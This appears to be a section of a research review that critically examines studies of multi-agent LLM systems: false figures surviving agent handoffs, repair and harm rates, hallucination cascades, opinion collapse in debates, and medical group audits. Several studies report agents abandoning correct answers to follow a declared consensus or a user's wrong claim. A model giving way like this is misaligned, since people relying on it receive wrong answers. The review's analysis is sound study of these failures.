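Better models still miss some errors, even at the first stage. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's altered output to four other models, which found between 51% and 87% of the errors. Changed percentages were the easiest to detect because the results often looked absurd. A model with no filings to check against can miss a dollar amount that is wrong by a fifth, because the amount is still plausible.

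Detection rates may fall, however, either because errors become harder to recognise or because they are no longer in the text. Singh and Pawar later ran the same kind of chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash and recorded whether each false figure was still present. The share still present fell from 96.8% in the researcher's output to 92.2% in the analyst's, 65.9% in the writer's and 60.7% in the reviewer's. Most of the loss came when the writer condensed the analysis into a short report. The 23.7% of errors that Singh and Pawar count as surviving undetected therefore probably include some that the writer had left out.

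A false figure can influence a report that doesn't mention it. A report that mentions an 8.3% rise in costs but not the false figure of $71.2 billion would count as free of the error, although the rise depends on that figure. Neither the detection rates nor the presence of the original number can measure how much of the final report is wrong because of the error. Measuring that would require comparing each report with the one the same chain wrote from the unaltered figures.

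### Checking figures at each handoff

Singh and Pawar's remedy is a gate at every handoff, a program that compares the numbers in the message with reference values and flags the wrong ones so that the next agent can correct them. With three gates, 16.2% of the false figures remained in the final report, compared with 60.7% without gates. The share of reports with no false figures rose from 18.6% to 68.6%.

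The gates flagged a correct number only once in 266 interventions, but they made the reports slightly less coherent, and a score for internal consistency fell from 4.16 to 3.93 out of 5. In 87 of the interventions, the next agent removed the false figure without supplying the right one, which left a gap. The score does not measure accuracy, so a fluent report built on a false number can score higher than a correct one with a gap.

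In Singh and Pawar's experiment, a single check at the end of the chain left 58.4% of the false figures in place. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the final check could only detect errors, not change the report, so it could not have removed any of them. A fair test of timing would send the report back for correction when the final check found errors.

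They also use the gates to estimate how likely an error is to escape at each handoff. The gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors, so the escape probabilities are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The product of these probabilities gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%. They interpret the 89.3% as the share of errors that nobody can recover once a writer has worked them into a narrative.

That interpretation is doubtful, because the three rates appear to be shares of all 346 errors rather than of the errors still present at each gate. About three quarters of the false figures were already gone when the text reached the third gate, so it could not have flagged most of them. Multiplying the escape probabilities is valid only if each one describes the errors that got past the previous gates. Together, the three gates caught 76.9% of errors, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first gate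 caught alone. The advice to check figures before anyone calculates with them is still sound, but it is supported by the first gate's success rather than the third gate's low rate.

### Chains in which every agent sees the question

In other chains, later agents can work on the original question. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, gave multiple-choice questions to a planner, an executor and a critic. The planner proposed an answer, the executor answered after seeing the planner's, and the critic answered after seeing both. An agent repairs an answer by changing it from wrong to right, and harms it by doing the reverse.

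| Model | Executor: repaired | Executor: harmed | Critic: repaired | Critic: harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Every model repaired more answers than it harmed in both roles. But the repair rates are not directly comparable between models. They seem to be shares of all answers on AGIEval, a set of exam questions that is one of the three tests, so a model that receives few wrong answers can only have a low rate. Claude's rate as executor is high partly because it followed GPT-4o, which was wrong on 40% of these questions as planner. Gemini never followed GPT-4o as executor.

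Barrak's planner error rates allow a rough estimate of how many wrong answers each executor received. If each planner was equally accurate in all its chains, Claude received about 160 wrong answers as executor and repaired 79 of them. Gemini repaired 10 of about 74, and GPT-4o repaired 12 of about 142. Claude was therefore better at repairing errors, but it still missed about half of them. Gemini's repair rate was low for a model that answered 92% of these questions correctly on its own, but more than half of the wrong answers it received came from another copy of Gemini, probably on questions that are hard for Gemini.

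Barrak also compared simple chains with ones that used a structured handoff, and credits the structure with gains of up to 36 percentage points. The largest gain was on programming questions, where the accuracy of a chain of three copies of Claude rose from 61% to 98%. But in the structured chains, the Claude planner was already right 96% of the time before any handoff. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from something that affected the first answer, such as a different prompt.

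In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, but no reference documents. To score an answer, they divided it into separate claims, compared each claim with a set of verified facts and also had a language model judge it. The resulting hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning fewer unsupported claims.

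In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The averages for individual models match the averages for positions to six decimal places, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The score might therefore have fallen because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, rather than because later agents corrected earlier ones.

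A further test put the three models in all six possible orders, which helps to separate the two explanations. Chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, so the last model matters a good deal. But GPT-5.3 also improved on its score of about 0.42 from answering first when it could see two earlier answers. Having a second try may account for some of that improvement, since a single model that revised its own answer reached 0.371.

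Factual accuracy, by contrast, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains. To explain this, Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, reduced the error in 19%, left 21% as false as before and increased the error in 7%. It deleted another 11%, and distorted or removed 4% that had been accurate. An agent can therefore lower the hallucination score by removing claims.

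### Predicting a chain from its links

Measuring how each agent changes an error might make it possible to predict the result of a whole chain without running it. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, tried this with preferences rather than factual errors. Three copies of DeepSeek each chose among five ways of answering, such as working step by step or citing evidence. When another agent compared two of an agent's answers, the method behind the winning answer became more likely and the method behind the losing one less likely. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how much the agent's probabilities had changed relative to their original size.

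In one run, these movements along a chain were 0.254, 0.113 and 0.191. Liu multiplied them to get 0.0055, found an average product of 0.0126 over four runs, and concluded that less than 2% of the original preference survives three handoffs. This does not follow, because a movement measures how much an agent's probabilities changed, not how much of its evaluator's preference it absorbed. The product of three such numbers would be small however much of the preference was passed on.

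A more basic problem is that the average change in probabilities did not differ significantly when Liu replaced the evaluators' choices with coin flips as a control. The change was 0.202 in one comparison and 0.149 in another with real evaluators, and 0.134 and 0.169 with coin flips. Liu also reports that preferences became more concentrated when all three agents evaluated one another, but the agents started with equal probabilities for the five methods, so any change would have made them more concentrated. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that preferences fade in a chain or grow in a group.

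Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, have a more convincing version of the same idea. They ran each system with and without a planted error and measured how the text going into and coming out of every agent changed. Since a factual error might lead to an irrelevant answer as well as a false one, they scored several kinds of change at once. For a chain of three agents, the predicted change in the final answer is

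y = M₃A₃M₂A₂M₁z

where z is the change in the first agent's input, each M converts a change in an agent's input into a change in its output, and each A converts the previous agent's output into the next agent's input. With only one kind of error, all of these would be ordinary numbers, and the equation would multiply the error by a separate factor for each agent. The averaging model of a chain is the special case in which every agent has the same factor.

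Yu and colleagues tested this on chains, debates and four other arrangements, using three Qwen models. They predicted how the conditions would rank by how strongly they passed errors on, and the predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one. The correlation was 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. Local measurements can therefore indicate which arrangements are most vulnerable, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether the predicted size of an error is right.

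### Whether access to the evidence explains the disagreement

One hypothesis that could reconcile these results is that errors fade when every agent has the original evidence and persist when each agent has only its predecessor's text.

| Experiment | What later agents had besides earlier agents' output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* | All the official evidence | 54% of the shift gone after two handoffs |
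| Barrak | The full question | About six repairs for every harm on AGIEval |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The question, but no documents | Hallucination score down by 36%, partly because the models differed |
| Singh and Pawar | Nothing | 37% of the false figures gone after three handoffs |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but imperfectly. Under the averaging models, an agent with no evidence of its own should pass an error on at full strength, yet more than a third of Singh and Pawar's false figures disappeared. Many of these were probably omitted rather than corrected, because a writer with a word limit drops true and false figures alike. The recall and financial experiments also differ in their models, their tasks and what they count as an error, so the gap between 54% and 37% might have nothing to do with evidence.

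Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative. Singh and Pawar's gates brought the reference values back into the chain at every handoff, and error survival fell from 60.7% to 16.2%. That supports the hypothesis, although the gates also identified the wrong numbers, in addition to giving agents access to evidence. Yu and colleagues used their measurements to choose an agent that seemed to be introducing errors, then gave it documents retrieved for the original question. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points compared with no retrieval. Some of that gain could come from the extra information rather than from better resistance to upstream errors.

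Gong and colleagues tested the role of evidence directly, though only at one handoff. They gave five models questions from five tests, with and without the relevant evidence and with and without an upstream message. In all 25 combinations of model and test, the message had a more favourable effect on accuracy when the agent had no evidence, as one would expect if agents with evidence rely less on the message.

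But agents that had the evidence could still be misled. Of 2,667 questions they could answer correctly from the evidence alone, they got 297 (11%) wrong after reading the message, and in one combination the figure was 32%. In 77 of the 82 harmful flips that the researchers examined, the agent had switched to the exact wrong answer in the message.

Evidence can also go unused in longer runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the first error. The typical failure passed through five recorded steps before it became visible. In 90% of the failed runs from Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent directs several others, the run contained evidence against the error, but the agents did not use it. The study covered only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents use such evidence and recover.

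The hypothesis therefore holds only in a weaker form. Agents need access to the evidence to correct an error reliably, but many will repeat the error even with the evidence. None of these experiments varied access to the original evidence along a whole chain while keeping everything else the same. Singh and Pawar's pipeline would suit such a test. One could plant the same false figures in two runs, give the filings to every agent in one run and only to the researcher in the other, and compare both final reports with one written from the true figures.

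## Experiments and audits on groups that read one another's answers

When an agent reads several answers at once, the number of peers who agree is evidence for their answer. Suppose a reviewer that is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions finds that three equally accurate peers all disagree with it. If the four agents make mistakes independently, the odds are 16 to 1 that the peers are right, and the reviewer should give way. If the peers are copies of one model that always answer alike, they count as one opinion, and the odds are even. In many of the experiments on groups, the peers' shared answer is wrong by design. These experiments can therefore measure how readily an agent gives way, but not how often giving way would be a mistake in practice.

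### The number of peers

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Asch's experiment on unanimous groups for four small open models. Each model first answered factual questions alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then showed it a dialogue in which one to nine participants had all chosen the same wrong answer, and asked it to answer next. All the models conformed to some extent. As the number of participants grew, Llama-3-8B kept its own answer less often and gave the group's more often. When the participants chose their answers at random, adding more of them had little effect on its accuracy, so the conformity came from the group's agreement rather than the length of the dialogue.

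A longer unanimous list also repeats the wrong answer more times. Zhu and colleagues replaced the list with one sentence saying that all the earlier participants had chosen that answer. The models conformed substantially less, even though the sentence gave the same information about the votes. An agent that weighed the votes as evidence would respond to both versions the same way. Repetition therefore probably explains some of the effect of group size. This fits Hu and Qu's finding that unattributed lines stating a wrong answer can displace a right one.

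*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed a model among six other agents and varied how many of them shared an opinion. Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six to three. In another version of the test, however, Qwen2-72B's rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six disagreed with the others.

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, varied the numbers on both sides. Some peers agreed with GPT-4o mini's own answer, and the others gave the option it had ranked second. The prompt presented these opinions in five ways. For each one, the researchers measured how often the model changed its answer and how strongly the change correlated with the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. These are the results for factual questions:

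| How the prompt presented the peers | Answers changed | Correlation with supporters minus opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of peers behind each answer | 22% | −0.23 |
| Percentage behind each answer | 22% | −0.37 |
| List of names behind each answer | 21% | −0.23 |
| One line per peer | 21% | −0.14 |
| One line per peer, with a reason | 30% | −0.07 |

When the model saw reasons as well as answers, it changed its answer more often, and the size of the group had almost no effect. Agents in a debate usually exchange reasons, so experiments that show only votes may exaggerate the effect of group size. The model also changed its answer more often when the opponents' answers came first.

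### How sure the agent is

An agent's confidence in its own answer is a good predictor of whether it will conform. Zhu and colleagues found that models had been significantly more confident in their solo answers to questions on which they never followed the group than to questions on which they followed it at least once. Conformity also rose with difficulty. Across 57 exam subjects, Llama-3-8B's accuracy and conformity had a correlation of −0.78.

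*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found an even stronger correlation, −0.92, after averaging results for each of the 57 subjects across 23 models. A model's size did not predict its conformity. On short factual questions, models abandoned 77.5% of correct answers that were numbers and 59.8% of those that were people's names when a group unanimously gave a wrong answer. The paper concludes that models conform most when they have no way to check the answer.

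The same pattern appears when the pressure comes from a user. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), models were 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more likely to abandon an answer they were unsure of than one they were certain of, depending on the test. Giving way more readily when unsure may be reasonable.

Cho and colleagues found that an agent more readily adopts a peer's answer if it already considered that answer plausible. With one peer, GPT-4o mini changed its answer 48% of the time if the peer gave the model's second choice and 29% if the peer gave the option the model thought least likely. The researchers attribute conformity to the gap between an agent's confidence in itself and the confidence it perceives in its peers. Their measure of perceived confidence is misleading, because it is the probability that the agent itself had given to the peer's answer. The peer in this experiment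 expressed no confidence. On graduate-level science questions, the model also switched more often when the peer was described as an expert in the question's field (72%) than in another field (46%).

Zhu and colleagues varied how confidently the participants worded their answers. "I am sure it is Kings" produced more conformity than "I think it is Kings" in all four models. Hedged answers such as "I guess it's Kings" reduced conformity in Llama-3 and Gemma-2 but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2, so hedging an upstream agent's answer does not reliably make the agents that read it less likely to conform.

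Models' tendency to conform seems to originate in the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text, rather than in the later training that makes chatbots agreeable. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction-trained models conformed less than the base models they came from. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, found that base models from four families replaced correct answers in much the same way as their instruction-trained versions. In their experiments, simulated agreement among peers led models to replace 44% to 98% of correct answers with wrong ones, and instruction training partly reduced this effect.

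### Agents that have the evidence and follow the group

An agent given the evidence has less reason to follow its peers. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 find an identification code by linking three facts scattered among unrelated log entries. Every prompt also contained a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. Some prompts mentioned no peers. Others mentioned one auditor who would review the answer but had expressed no view. The rest mentioned two, three or five auditors who had already agreed on the wrong code. No auditor took part, so the models were responding to a description of a group.

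The researchers surrounded the task with text from three benchmarks, using 100 prompts from each and 25 combinations of auditors, for 22,500 trials in total. The benchmarks served only as background, and the models did not have to answer their questions. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model and background text | No peers | 1 peer, no view | 2 peers | 3 peers | 5 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
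| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 75% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

With SWE-bench text as the background, Gemini's score fell from 100% to 83% when the prompt named two peers, and was 95% when it named five. Claude was right every time with the other two backgrounds, no matter how many peers the prompt named.

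Shehata and Li conclude that GPT-5.4's independence collapses with two peer auditors. But the single auditor had no view, so adding a second also introduced the agreed wrong answer. One auditor who endorsed the wrong code might have lowered accuracy as much. Accuracy mostly recovered with more than two auditors, although the combinations of auditors changed as well as their number. The results are better evidence that a declared consensus matters than that group size matters.

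The auditors' names also affected accuracy, but not consistently. With SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 was right 29% of the time when all five auditors were GPT and 47% when all five were Claude. With GAIA text, the figures were 62% and 43%, so GPT-5.4 did not generally defer more to GPT auditors. The order of the names mattered in some pairs. With one Claude and one GPT auditor, GPT-5.4 scored 21% when Claude was listed first and 31% when GPT was first.

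Shehata and Li claim that models work out the right answer and then give the group's answer instead. A judge from a different company scored each reasoning trace from 1 to 5 according to how many of the three facts it cited. With SWE-bench text and two peers, GPT-5.4 averaged 3.40. Shehata and Li divide this by 5 to get 0.68, subtract the accuracy of 0.23, and treat the difference of 0.45 as a sign that the model derived right answers and then discarded them.

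The gap is suggestive, but it doesn't measure the share of answers that the model knew and withheld, because the score counts cited facts, not whether the reasoning reached the right code. A trace that cites nothing still gets 0.2. Low scores are no more reliable, since GPT-5.4 averaged 1.07 with GAIA text and no peers while getting every answer right. Brown and colleagues have clearer examples of the behaviour, in which judges stated the right conclusion before overriding it. Recording the code that each trace reached before the final answer would measure how often this happens here.

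### What a unanimous answer is worth

Cho and colleagues also ran groups of five copies of GPT-4o mini on 500 exam questions that the model was unsure about. Each copy answered, read the other four answers and revised its own. The researchers counted a group as right only if all five agreed on the right answer. Dividing that figure by the share of groups that agreed on anything gives the reliability of a unanimous answer:

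| Condition | Unanimous groups | Unanimous and right | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 13% | 4% | about 31% |
| First answers, with chain-of-thought | 28% | 23% | about 82% |
| After reading peers, in mixed formats | 56% | 18% | about 32% |
| After reading graduates' answers with reasons, opponents first | 54% | 29% | about 54% |
| After reading school-leavers' answers without reasons, supporters first | 69% | 16% | about 23% |

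When the copies read one another's answers in mixed formats, they were unanimous four times as often, but their unanimous answers were hardly more reliable. Agreement was a good sign that an answer was correct when the copies reasoned separately, though they may have agreed mainly on the easier questions.

Cho and colleagues argue that stronger herding raised group accuracy to 29%, since agents changed their answers most often in that condition. But it was also the only revision condition in which every peer gave a reason, and the reasons could have helped directly. Telling agents to be agreeable or stubborn had almost no effect. They changed 55% of their answers with either instruction or with neither.

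### A user's mistake in a group discussion

A group can also amplify an error that comes from outside it. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user endorsed a wrong answer to an exam question, and the models had to support or oppose the claim. They first judged it independently, then repeatedly read one another's latest verdicts and chose again. Accuracy fell as the discussion went on.

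The proposed remedy is to tell each agent which of its peers tend to give in to users. To rank the models, the researchers measured how often each one, working alone, agreed with a user's wrong answer that differed from its own. When agents saw this ranking beside their peers' verdicts, accuracy rose during the discussion instead of falling, and the final majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often than without the ranking. The smallest Llama model gained the most, 22 points. On 15 new subjects, Kasprova and colleagues report a gain of 14%.

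The user was always wrong, so any prompt that made agents more suspicious of agreement could have raised accuracy. Rankings based on real behaviour did better than random ones, which suggests that the information in them helped, but the experiment did not test whether the same rankings would lead a group to reject a user who was right.

The study had no condition in which agents reconsidered the claim alone for the same number of rounds, so some of the decline might have happened without peers.

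### Groups compared with the same agents working alone

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, included that missing comparison. They gave 25 agents a role, such as nurse or accountant, and a position on abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move left. Twelve agents started on each side and one was neutral. They also told thirteen of the agents to favour information that supported their beliefs, as people do. All the agents in a run used the same small open model, either Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B.

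Each discussion lasted ten rounds. In every round after the first, each agent read its own previous argument and those of its neighbours, then wrote a new one. The agents did not see one another's roles or stated positions. Each group run had a matching solo run, in which the same agents reread only their own arguments. Both runs began with the same first-round texts, so any difference between them arose after that round.

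Another model, Gemma-2-9B, read each argument and placed its author's stance x on a seven-point scale from −1 to +1. The spread of opinion among the N = 25 agents in a round is the variance:

σ² = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

x̄ is the average stance. The loss caused by reading peers is the solo run's variance in round 10 minus the group run's. Three models, four topics and three random seeds gave 36 solo runs. The researchers ran a group version of each in three networks, for a total of 108 group runs.

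| Who each agent could read | Average variance in round 10 | Average loss since round 1 | Runs with less variance than the solo run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.324 | 44% | – |
| About 6 agents, mostly nearby on a ring | 0.165 | 70% | 31 of 36 |
| About 7 agents, mostly in the same one of two communities | 0.097 | 82% | 33 of 36 |
| All 24 others | 0.075 | 86% | 34 of 36 |

In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less variety than the same agents working alone. But average variance, which started at 0.573, also fell in the solo runs, by about 0.25 compared with about 0.46 in the groups. More than half of the groups' loss would therefore have occurred without contact between agents.

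The solo loss may partly come from the prompts. Nearly all of it happened between the first and second rounds, and only the first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned position. The groups' fall was also 62% to 69% complete by round 2, which is a reason for designers who want independent checks to collect answers before agents read one another.

In 53 runs, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side, and in 21 of these, all 25 agents held the same extreme position. Averaging of the kind DeGroot described would have brought groups that started so evenly divided close to neutral. The average distance from neutral began at 0.70 and rose to 0.78 in the groups, but fell to 0.60 among agents working alone, so a shared default opinion does not fully explain the result either. Agents working alone did drift somewhat toward one side. Discussion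 may have amplified this small imbalance, because agents on the larger side wrote more of the arguments that everyone read.

The network had less effect than it appears to in the table. Only the difference between the fully connected network and the ring was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers used the agents' self-declared positions. The main result held with those positions, which also showed less variance in 98 of 108 runs.

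Fadel and colleagues then tested three ways of preserving disagreement:

- In Private Anchor, each agent writes a private reply as well as a public one, and the prompt tells it to lean on its own view.
- Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate removes names, merges near-duplicate arguments and brings back arguments from a side that has almost vanished. An agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and its recorded stance moves only if both answers move in the same direction. Agents that stop changing also have to answer an argument for the opposite side.
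- In Role-Grounding Reasoning, each agent begins with an observation from its own role, and the prompt tells it that agreement is not a reason.

| Strategy | Variance in round 10 | Runs with more variance than without it | Average round when variance had halved | Runs in which it halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | – | 2.8 | 105 of 108 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 3.9 | 89 of 108 |
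| Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 4.0 | 91 of 108 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 3.6 | 84 of 108 |

The strategies delayed the point at which variance halved by about one round but rarely prevented it from halving. The average delay slightly understates their benefit because it excludes runs in which variance never halved. Private Anchor's private replies showed no delay.

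The second strategy performed best, and none of its runs ended with all the agents in exactly the same position. But its rule blocks many changes of stance by design, and it uses Gemma's readings to decide which changes to allow. It may have made agents less responsive to arguments, even good ones. As with the recall votes, the topics have no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents' judgments got worse. The models were also small, and larger ones might behave differently.

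### Deciding which peer to trust

An agent in a group needs to resist unreliable peers and still listen to one who knows something the others do not. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested these abilities separately. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world. One of them lies at a fixed rate about facts that affect the decisions, and nobody warns the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

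Because of the overlap, a false report eventually contradicts an honest one, so the liar can be detected. Anthropic compared the agents with a policy that trusts every report and one that excludes the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As false reports became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

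The other test is what psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all have support the wrong option, but each agent also has private facts that, taken together, show the other option is right. The agents discuss the choice and then vote. Across 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in sharing or using the facts.

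A group can score below 50%, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favor the wrong answer. It can fail because an agent never mentions its private fact or because the others discount it. The final vote does not show which of these happened, although they need different remedies.

More scepticism would help agents in the first test and hurt them in the second. An agent that ignored any report nobody else confirmed could neutralise the lying scout, but it would also discard a private fact, which by design nobody else can confirm. Anthropic therefore argues that raising or lowering an agent's general level of trust will fix one failure and worsen the other. Brown and colleagues' guard instruction had a similar drawback at a single handoff, where it reduced both harmful and helpful flips.

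Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so the trade-off applies to an agent's general level of trust in its peers, not to its ability. An agent can do better by making its trust depend on a peer's record and on whether that peer could have known what it reports. Human institutions also help with this. In Anthropic's examples, courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and markets penalise people with a reputation for manipulation. Agents that meet for one task have no record of one another to consult.

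### Coding the transcripts of medical groups

Researchers can also study groups by reading what the agents wrote. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), Zhu, Gu and colleagues examined six systems in which agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and combine their views into a diagnosis. Some cases were text only, and others included an image, such as a scan or a tissue slide.

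The researchers read 720 of 3,600 transcripts and grouped the problems they found into ten types. Two clinical experts then independently labelled another 360 transcripts and found no further types. Their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A language model then applied the scheme to 14,400 cases while the systems ran, without affecting the discussions.

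One of the ten types is authority bias. It applies when the step that combines the agents' views treats a speaker's role as sufficient reason to accept an answer, without checking the case material. In one example, two specialists kept answer A for a pelvic scan, but the final step followed the agent labelled Radiology and chose B. The automated auditor found authority bias in 28.8% of cases, with large differences between systems and types of case:

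| Cases | Share with authority bias |
|---|---|
| All cases | 28.8% |
| MedAgents, which can combine views several times | 49.4% |
| HealthcareAgent, which combines them once | 10.6% |
| Each of the three text datasets | Below 25% |
| The three image datasets | 41.3%, 44.6% and 47.6% |

The rate at each combining step rose from 35.3% in the first round to 63.2% in the second and 68.8% in the third. The rise may be because discussion makes an agent more deferential, or because the cases that reach a third round were contentious from the start.

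The auditor also over-reports failures. Three medical experts each judged 200 of its findings of failure and 200 of its findings of no failure, spread evenly over the ten types. The majority disagreed with 48 of the findings of failure but only six of the findings of no failure. If these error rates applied to authority bias, its true rate would be about 24% rather than 28.8%. The experts also sometimes disagreed with one another (kappa = 0.63).

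Some of the categories are hard to interpret even when the label is accurate. Agents repeated their initial views in 98.4% of cases, and in more than 94% for every underlying model, but an agent that was right at the start should keep its view. A better-defined failure is the loss of a correct minority view, in which an agent gives the right answer but the final step keeps the majority's wrong one. This happened in 5.1% of cases. In one, a radiology agent correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the final step kept the opinion of the two agents who thought they were normal.

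Coding the transcripts cannot establish that a role label caused a decision, as these two scans show. Following the radiologist counted as a failure in the first, while overruling one produced the error in the second. A radiologist's opinion of a scan deserves extra weight, and the final step might have chosen that agent's argument even without the label. Transcripts may also fail to show a label's influence, as the judges' explanations did in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. To establish the cause, the same discussion would have to be rerun with the labels swapped and the arguments unchanged.

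Transcripts can reveal where an error entered the discussion. In one case from the audit, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the picture as an operation. The other agents built on that description, and the group unanimously chose the wrong answer. A check of the answers alone would not have found the agent's mistake, because its first answer was correct.

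## Experiments that hide the earlier answer

Forensic scientists hid earlier answers from examiners long before anyone chained language models. In blind verification, a second examiner compares two fingerprints without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking for DNA evidence, in which the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the interpretation before seeing the suspect's profile. Itiel Dror and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of comparison in 2015. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, lets examiners revise the first analysis after seeing the suspect's sample, but limits the revisions and requires a record of them.

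The designer of a chain controls every word the next agent reads, so masking can be more selective than it is in a laboratory. The accounts example allows at least six forms:

| What the designer hides | What the reviewer sees besides the accounts |
|---|---|
| Everything | Nothing. A program compares the two forecasts afterwards |
| The answer | The analyst's reasons, without the 20% |
| The rationale | The 20%, without the reasons |
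| The author | The 20% and the reasons, but not who wrote them |
| Selected messages | Some of the forecasts, if there are several analysts |
| Everything at first | The analyst's forecast, once the reviewer has recorded its own |

Masking can reduce the earlier answer's influence without making the final answer more accurate. A reviewer that never sees the analyst's forecast can't anchor on it, so hiding everything eliminates harmful flips, but it also eliminates helpful ones and leaves the reviewer at its solo accuracy. Any gain has to come from combining the two answers in the next step.

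### Solving the question without seeing the candidates

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, built a system that hides everything. It works in four steps:

1. A base model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, reasons through a question. The system records the answer the model favours at an intermediate point, if it is confident enough there, and the answer it finally gives.
2. If the two answers agree, or there is no confident intermediate answer, the system returns the final one.
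3. If they differ, three other models (DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini) each solve the question from scratch. They see neither candidate answer, none of the base model's reasoning and none of one another's work.
4. A program counts the results. If at least two solvers agree on a third answer, that answer wins. Otherwise the candidate with more support wins.

About 17% of questions reach the third step. Shen and Yao compared this system with two others that used the same four models and showed them more. In the exchange system, all four models answered, read one another's answers, revised once and voted. In the judge system, all four answered separately and the base model then read the answers and chose one. These are the average accuracies over seven tests:

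| System | Base model Qwen3-4B | Base model Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 70.77% | 72.50% |
| Judge | 71.45% | 72.93% |
| Exchange | 72.56% | 73.99% |
| Solvers that see no candidates | 73.82% | 74.95% |

The masked system beat the exchange system by about one percentage point and used about 30% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. But about half of the lead in score with the smaller base model, and nine tenths of it with the larger one, came from a single test, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The systems also differ in more than masking, since the exchange system runs every model on every question and gives each model one vote, while the masked system calls the other three only when the base model has wavered.

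Another of Shen and Yao's experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of masking. They gave the same three outside models both of Qwen3-8B's candidate answers, with the full reasoning behind each, and asked them to pick one. The candidates were unlabeled and appeared in balanced order. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, the majority of the models picked the final answer in 93% of disagreements. The published percentages correspond to 43 disagreements. Exactly one candidate was right in 34 of these, and the models chose it in 16 of the 34. When the same models solved the questions without seeing the candidates, the system got 24 of the 43 right.

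The difference between 56% and 37% is large, but masking may not be the cause. In the other nine disagreements, both candidates were wrong, so the reviewers had to pick a wrong answer, whereas the solvers could still find the right one. Those nine cases could in principle account for the whole gap of eight. A fairer comparison would use a reviewer that saw both candidates but could also give a different answer.

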